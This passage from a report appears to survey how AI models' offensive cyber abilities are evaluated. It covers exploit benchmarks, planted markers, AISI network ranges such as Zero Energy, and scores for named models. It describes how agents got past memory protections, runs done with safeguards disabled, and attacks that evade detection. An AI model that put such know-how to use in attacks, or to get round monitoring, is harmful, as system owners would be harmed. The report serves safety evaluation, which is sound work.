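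That is good agreement, although the researchers picked the best of 12 combinations using the same logs, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is. The choice of summariser mattered a lot, because a judge can't credit a step that the summary leaves out or distorts. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, all four judges did worse than chance, with kappas from −0.11 to −0.33.

DeepRed's scoring loses more of the flag's objectivity than the other three do, although its milestones are concrete. An agent that finds a new route to the goal may also skip several milestones and lose credit for them, but Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no such case in the logs they read.

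#### Sixteen machine-checked steps in ExploitBench

ExploitBench gives the agent a known V8 flaw and the patch that fixed it. Two of its 16 checks test whether the agent's input reaches the code the patch changed. Three more test whether the input makes the vulnerable version fail but not the patched one. Four test for limited control of memory inside V8's sandbox, which is meant to contain such errors. Five test for leaks of memory addresses and for control of memory outside the sandbox. The last two test whether the exploit can redirect the program and run code of the attacker's choice.

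Many of the memory checks work like small dynamic flags. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the grader puts a new random number where the exploit shouldn't be able to read it and checks whether the exploit returns that number. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained fixed memory addresses, and none earned credit, because the addresses changed between rounds.

Nine models attempted 41 flaws, with three runs on each and a limit of 300 turns per run. The table gives the number of flaws on which five of them reached each stage:

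| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Leak or control outside it | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A flag for code execution would have separated Mythos Preview from the other four models, which would all have scored zero. The intermediate steps show that three of those four could gain some control of memory, and that the sandbox stopped them almost every time.

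The sandbox was the hardest step for Mythos Preview too. Of the 35 flaws on which it gained some control inside the sandbox, it got outside on 21 (60%), and it reached code execution on 18 of those 21 (86%). Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview met no such barrier, but they base this on the 21 flaws on which it had already got past the sandbox.

They also argue that the other models lacked the necessary reasoning, not time, because their runs stopped with widely varying numbers of turns left. But an agent may stop early out of habit, and even a detailed, objective score depends on the scaffold. When Lee and Brumley added reminders to keep going and submit partial results, GPT-5.5 gained some control of memory on 22 flaws instead of 13, though it still never reached code execution. With the same reminders, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because about three times as many connection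 failures ended its runs.

Later models have done better. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists scores of about 70% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench. These appear to be percentages of capabilities, so they aren't comparable with Mythos Preview's 18 completed exploits out of 41.

Of the four methods, ExploitBench comes closest to checking every step as objectively as a flag checks the final result. But its checks had to be built into one particular program, so testing an attack on a website or a company network would need new ones.

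#### Planted markers in FrontierCyber

Irregular's FrontierCyber, released in June 2026, tests models on real systems without adding flaws to them. Nobody knows the solution in advance, so there is no list of steps to check. Instead, Irregular plants markers, including unusual strings, files and database entries, according to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*. On one phone, it installed an app with a unique name. A web browser shouldn't be able to see which apps are on the phone, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's restrictions.

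A marker of this kind is a flag placed partway through the attack, and the same conditions apply to it. Like a flag, it can miss a success, since an agent that gets past the restriction but never looks at the list of apps leaves no trace.

Complete successes are easy to confirm from a hidden flag or the state of the system. But Irregular also gives credit for genuine bugs, useful footholds and parts of an exploit. Human experts and a scoring agent that follows expert-graded examples assess this partial progress. FrontierCyber's scores are therefore objective when an agent triggers a marker, but otherwise depend on judgement. Readers can tell which scores are which only if Irregular reports the two kinds separately.

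### Two agents with no flag

Suppose two agents attack the same V8 flaw and neither captures the flag. The first has found an input that crashes the program. The second can also write any value to any address in the sandbox's memory. The crash alone can interrupt a service, and the controlled write is a step toward taking over the program, though the agent would still have to escape the sandbox.

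On ExploitBench, the first agent would pass the two checks for reaching the code, and three more if its crash satisfied all three comparisons, for a total of five. The second would pass up to four more than that, for a maximum of nine out of 16. The 16 steps are not equally difficult, so passing nine doesn't mean that the agent is 56% of the way to a working exploit. The difference between the models in the table suggests that the hardest part is still to come.

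The other three methods might miss the difference. In a Cybench-style test, both agents could name the function that contains the flaw. The result of a DeepRed-style test would depend on the published solution. If its writer went straight from the crash to the finished exploit, the test would have no milestone between them. A FrontierCyber marker would catch an agent that read a secret, but a write reveals nothing, so the tester would need a marker that records any change to itself.

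A safety team has good reason to treat the two agents differently. In Lee and Brumley's main test, GPT-5.5 passed every check except the last on one flaw. With Codex, OpenAI's own command-line scaffold, it achieved code execution on that flaw in a run that cost $17.80. A flag check would have shown a sudden change from failure to success, but the intermediate checks had already shown how close the model was. This is only one case, and many agents that gain some control of memory never get further.

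### Harmful outputs without a natural flag

Partial credit helps when an attack has steps that a program can observe. Some harmful outputs have no natural flag, or have an effect that depends on people. For most of these, testers can still build an effect that a program can check, but the result then depends more on the test's design.

**Phishing text** is meant to persuade someone to reveal a password or open a file. A tester could send messages to people who have agreed to take part, and record who enters a dummy password on a harmless page. This gives an objective count, but whether the participants resemble real victims is still a matter of judgement, and people who know they are in a study may be more careful. The test would also need about 680 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 15%. Using language models as the victims would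 be far cheaper, but the result would again be a judge verdict.

**Malware that persists or avoids detection** has effects that a program can check. The tester can install a harmless stand-in on an isolated machine, restart the machine and see whether the stand-in still returns a fresh random string. Security software on the same machine can record any alarms it raises. Someone has to judge whether this software resembles what real targets use, and a result may be out of date after the next update.

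Most current tests don't measure persistence or evasion. Lee and Brumley exclude both from ExploitBench, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists persistence among the things its challenges don't cover. AISI tested Mythos Preview on ranges that did not penalize the agent for actions that would trigger alerts. It plans to use ranges with active monitoring, which would make detection part of the score.

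**Denial of service** is easier to verify, since a program can check whether a service still responds, as CVE-Bench does. The tester still has to decide how long an outage must last to count. Whether the attack would work on a larger system is harder to judge. A single request that crashes a server because of a software flaw would probably crash a larger copy of that server too. But a flood of traffic that overwhelms a small test container is almost no evidence that the same attack would overwhelm a service running on thousands of machines.

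**Target selection** means deciding whom or what to attack. In a simulated company, the tester can make one machine out of ten vulnerable and check whether the agent picks it. An agent choosing at random would be right 10% of the time, but would be right in all five of five separately randomised companies only once in 100,000 tries. This test measures whether the agent can find a weak target, but not whether it can tell which target is worth attacking. That depends on what the attacker wants, and for real organisations there is no known correct answer to check against.

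Advice to a human attacker may be the most important gap in flag-based testing, because the person supplies the skills that the agent lacks. For example, a model that fails a challenge because it can't install a library could still help someone who can install it. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* found that models correctly answered open-ended questions about hacking techniques at a higher rate than agents in earlier studies solved challenges.

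Flags can also measure how much a model helps human attackers. The tester randomly gives some participants access to the model and others only ordinary resources such as web search, then compares how many flags each group captures. The flag check stays objective, but the tester has to choose participants with the right level of skill, since a model may help beginners a great deal and experts hardly at all. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) instead combines Cybench and tests of security knowledge with assessments by expert red teams, who try attacks in realistic environments. Experts can notice useful advice that never leads to a flag, but they may struggle to judge how much of it a beginner could use.

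## How far challenge results carry over to real targets

A model that captures flags reliably may still fail against a real company, because most challenges leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. A typical challenge makes the attacker's work easier in five ways:

- The target has a flaw, and the solver knows it. An attacker can spend weeks on a real program without finding anything worth exploiting.
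- The target is small, often a single program or website. On a company network, most machines are of no use to the attacker, who has to work out which ones matter.
- Standard defences are often off or missing.
- Nobody is watching, so the agent can scan and guess as noisily as it likes.
- Failure costs nothing. If an attack crashes the target, the tester resets it, but a crash on a real server may lead someone to investigate and repair the flaw.

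No single test removes all five simplifications, but several remove one or more of them.

### Exploits with standard defences on

ExploitGym's main results come from targets with standard defences turned off. Wang and colleagues then turned the defences on and had each model retry the tasks it had solved. The flag was still a random string that an agent could reach only through unauthorised code execution.

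The userspace, V8 and kernel targets all used address randomisation, which loads a program at an unpredictable place in memory so that an exploit can't rely on fixed addresses. The userspace programs also had a check for overwritten memory, and V8 had its memory sandbox. The kernel tasks also had a setting that controlled access to user namespaces, which can expose more of the kernel to attack.

| Model | Userspace | V8 | Kernel | All tasks | Share kept |
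|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
| Four other models | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 | 0% |

Of the 369 successes without defences, 69 remained with defences on. The stronger models kept a larger share, so no single factor converts a score without defences into a score with them. Dividing by 3.5 would be about right for Mythos Preview but would greatly overestimate GPT-5.4's score with defences.

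The defences probably account for slightly less of the fall than the table suggests. Each model had one attempt per task, and the researchers reran only the tasks it had solved, this time with the defences on. Some of those reruns would have failed even without defences. If Mythos Preview could repeat 80% of its successes, for example, it would have solved about 126 of the 157 tasks again without defences, and the 45 it solved with them would be 36% of that number rather than 29%. A second run without defences would give the right baseline. The count also leaves out any task that a model might have solved only on a second attempt.

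GPT-5.4's V8 exploit, described earlier, began with an input that crashed only a developer build of V8 and produced a harmless error message on the ordinary one. The model understood the flaw but couldn't take over a target with the defences on, because it could no longer calculate the addresses it needed and the sandboxes blocked its final steps.

Some other agents got past address randomisation by changing only part of an address or by guessing the missing part, and some used known weaknesses in the V8 sandbox. Even these runs were easier than attacking a real browser, because the agents received a known flaw and an input that triggered it, and could reset the target after a crash. The V8 target was also only the JavaScript engine, while a browser such as Chrome runs the engine inside a further sandbox that an attacker would have to escape.

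### From one flaw to a whole network

AISI's expert-level challenges test one skill at a time, and a model succeeds by retrieving a hidden flag. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

In the same evaluation, AISI ran Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, which implies that the other seven attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps.

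A success rate of 73% on single challenges is compatible with 30% on a long attack. If an attack has *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing all of them is

*P* = *p*ⁿ

An attack with four consecutive steps that each had a 73% chance of success would succeed 28% of the time, even if every other step were certain. This isn't an estimate for The Last Ones, because its steps differ in difficulty and an agent can retry them. But it explains why an agent can score well on separate challenges and still often fail at an attack that combines them.

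AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a difference this large more than a third of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, the industrial range that the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten attempts. This result is better evidence of progress because no model had completed that range before.

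These ranges match real targets in size but in little else. They are networks of hosts and vulnerabilities that AISI describes as "arranged into sequential attack chains", and they start after the attacker has gained access. They had no active defenders or defensive tools, and setting off an alert carried no penalty for the agent. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access.

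### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a much harder range, with stronger security and no planted route to the goal. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separate groups of Windows systems, for general business, management, and research and development. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines, according to Help Net Security. The agent starts on an attacker's machine connected to the network, but it has no login for the company's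 systems. Its only guidance is the objective.

The objective is to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research systems. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password that a computer stores to check logins. This hash serves as a flag, although nobody planted it. Windows generates it from the password, an ordinary user can't read it, and a tester can check a recovered hash by comparing two strings.

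Capturing a hash like this is closer to real harm than finding a random string planted as a flag, because an attacker would want the hash to help gain control of the systems. But an agent that can guess the password can calculate the hash without capturing it, so the test is reliable only if the password is long and random.

The results changed completely from one generation of OpenAI's models to the next:

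| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, one further GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. Twelve successes in 12 runs make luck an unlikely explanation for a success, but they don't prove that the model always succeeds, since the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends down to about 74%.

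The models' behaviour is also evidence of skill. In AISI's account, they formed hypotheses about unfamiliar services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. None of the institute's earlier ranges had prompted this kind of behaviour. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up a solution.

### What made Zero Energy easier than a real network

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get them to do.

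The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system to respond to an incident. Over a run of 15 or 42 hours, a security team would have had many chances to notice the attack and disconnect a machine.

AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections that didn't work well with the range's virtual machines. One of them, Credential Guard, is designed to keep stored login secrets from attackers. Turning it off matters particularly because the objective was one of those secrets, a hash. It is uncertain how much harder the protections would have made the task, since the models might have found another way to get the hash.

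The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. That may have helped the models, but companies are often a few months behind on updates.

The router mistake described earlier put the models in what AISI calls "a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no login credentials. Security teams often deliberately test a network from this position to find out how much damage an intruder could do. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation and run separate tests from outside and inside the network.

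Zero Energy differed from a real company in some ways that could have made the attack harder. It had no staff to trick and no forgotten old systems, both of which give attackers ways in. It also lacked the cloud login services that most organisations now use. Leaving out those services removed some defences and some possible weaknesses, so the overall effect on difficulty is unclear.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautions that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models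 could break into some British company networks without human help.

### Real systems with no planted flaws

Zero Energy has no planted attack route, but AISI built the network. Irregular's FrontierCyber uses real systems, and its flags are the planted markers described earlier.

When an agent finds and exploits a flaw in a system people use, the result needs little extrapolation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model consistently found and exploited high-impact flaws across a range of targets, and that attackers using it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But the model did not successfully attack a fully hardened target.

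A model's failure is harder to interpret when the target is a real system. Cybench gives the time people took to solve each task, and CVE-Bench's developers reproduced an exploit for every flaw. When nobody has yet attacked a system successfully, any rating of its difficulty is a guess, and a model may fail because there is no usable flaw. The problem is milder in ExploitGym because every target has a known flaw, but Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every target and acknowledge that some may be impossible to exploit.

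Comparing models over time is also difficult, because responsible testers report the new flaws a model finds and developers fix them. Suppose one model breaks into ten of 50 systems and the developers fix all the flaws it used. A later model that also breaks into ten has done something harder, because the easiest routes are gone. The tester could keep the old versions for later models, but once the flaws are public, those models may have seen them in training, which is the same contamination problem that old competition challenges have.

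Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets also seems to conflict with OpenAI's assessment of the same model. Based on automated benchmarks and expert assessments, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

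The two assessments can both be right if the companies use "hardened" differently. Success on Zero Energy comes close to meeting OpenAI's condition about new strategies, because the models were given only an objective and found their own route through a network that AISI calls hardened. But some of the network's protections were off, and nobody was defending it. A tester who reports success against hardened targets should therefore list which defences were running.

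### Attacks that someone might notice

AISI has also tested agents on a copy of its own computing platform, with the same defences and detection systems as the live version. In this test, which had no flag, the agents reported security weaknesses, and every model found some worth fixing.

One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. AISI reports that a more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and ran a small sensor on its machines, flagged some of the aggressive behaviour as unusual. An organisation with only basic monitoring might get no warning of such an attack. However, the test covers one platform, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it in time.

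Detection matters most when an attacker needs many attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and each failed attempt leads defenders to shut the attacker out with probability *d*. An attacker who continues until one or the other happens has an overall chance of success of

*P* = *s* / [*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*]

If each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and nobody is watching, the attacker eventually succeeds. If defenders catch 10% of failed attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught drops to about 34%, and if they catch half, it drops to about 10%. An attacker whose attempts succeed 50% of the time still has a 91% chance when defenders catch 10% of failures. A test that allows unlimited attempts with no risk of being caught therefore overstates the danger from an unreliable model much more than from a reliable one.

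The formula leaves out detection during an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded, which is a serious risk in a long attack. A model can reduce that risk by hiding its activity, but this skill doesn't seem to have improved as fast as exploitation. On Irregular's small challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On vulnerability research and exploitation, Astra scored 100%, up from Sol's 85%. Progress on unmonitored ranges may therefore overstate progress against companies that monitor their networks closely.

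### Whether challenge scores predict results on harder targets

The most direct way to measure how far challenge results carry over would be to run many models on both simple challenges and realistic targets and correlate their scores. The results from Irregular, AISI and ExploitGym allow a cruder comparison.

On Irregular's small challenges that simulate network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Two models are too few to establish a correlation, and Irregular and AISI may have used different agent systems and budgets. But the example shows that models with similar scores near the top of an easy test can differ enormously on a hard one.

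One likely reason is that long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. If steps succeed independently, a model with a 94% chance of success at each of 32 steps would complete the attack 14% of the time, and a model with a 99% chance would complete it 72% of the time. Zero Energy may also require abilities that short challenges don't test, such as investigating an unfamiliar service over many hours.

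Length alone doesn't explain why some models do worse on ranges. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always solve the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite, which take a human expert eight to 12 hours. The Last Ones, a range estimated to take 20 hours, is less than twice as long as the longest of these. Both models often failed to finish it, even though they could use up to 40 times as many tokens.

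In ExploitGym, the top three models ranked in the same order with and without defences, but the gaps between them widened with defences. GPT-5.4 solved 45% as many tasks as GPT-5.5 without defences and 14% as many with them. The test design partly explains the matching order, since a model could retry with defences only the tasks it had already solved without them.

These comparisons suggest that a low score on simple challenges predicts failure on harder targets better than a high score predicts success. In ExploitGym, none of the four weakest models' exploits still worked once the defences were on. High scores predict less because easy tests become saturated. Zero Energy is now saturated too, so it can show that GPT-6.2 Astra is faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, but not whether it succeeds more often.

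### Why a score can understate the danger

Challenge scores may overstate what a model could do to a well-protected company, because the challenges lack defenders and defences. But most tests also leave out advantages that an attacker would have.

Human help is the most obvious reason a real attack could succeed where the agents in these tests failed. The agents work alone, but an attacker could redirect a model that is wasting time, supply a missing password or take over where it gets stuck. AISI acknowledges that a person steering the agent could improve the Zero Energy results, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Wang and colleagues similarly note that a skilled attacker could complete an unfinished exploit.

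An attacker can also use several models. In ExploitGym's main test, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120, but they had only 91 in common. An attacker with both could have exploited 186 flaws, 18% more than with Mythos Preview alone. Longer runs would add more, because Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after the two-hour limit.

For similar reasons, AISI regards its Zero Energy results as a minimum estimate of the models' capabilities. Engadget quotes the institute as saying that the models' new behaviour suggests "their capabilities likely exceed what we have shared".

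The number of possible targets matters as well. A challenge score is a success rate against targets the tester chose, whereas many criminals don't care which company they break into. If a model had only a 1% chance against each company and the outcomes were independent, an attacker who tried 300 companies would have a 95% chance of getting into at least one. A low success rate is therefore much less reassuring for a country with thousands of poorly defended companies than for a single well-defended company.

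AISI points out that a real attacker would also need to get into the network, avoid or outpace its security team, and get past the safeguards and monitoring on the model itself. The safeguards may be only a temporary barrier, because users can remove them from open-weight models. Haigh expects open models with cyber skills comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027, since AISI's tests put open models four to six months behind the best closed ones. That forecast is uncertain, because AISI warned that its finding that open models had narrowed the gap did not predict whether they would match the more recent jumps in capability from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.
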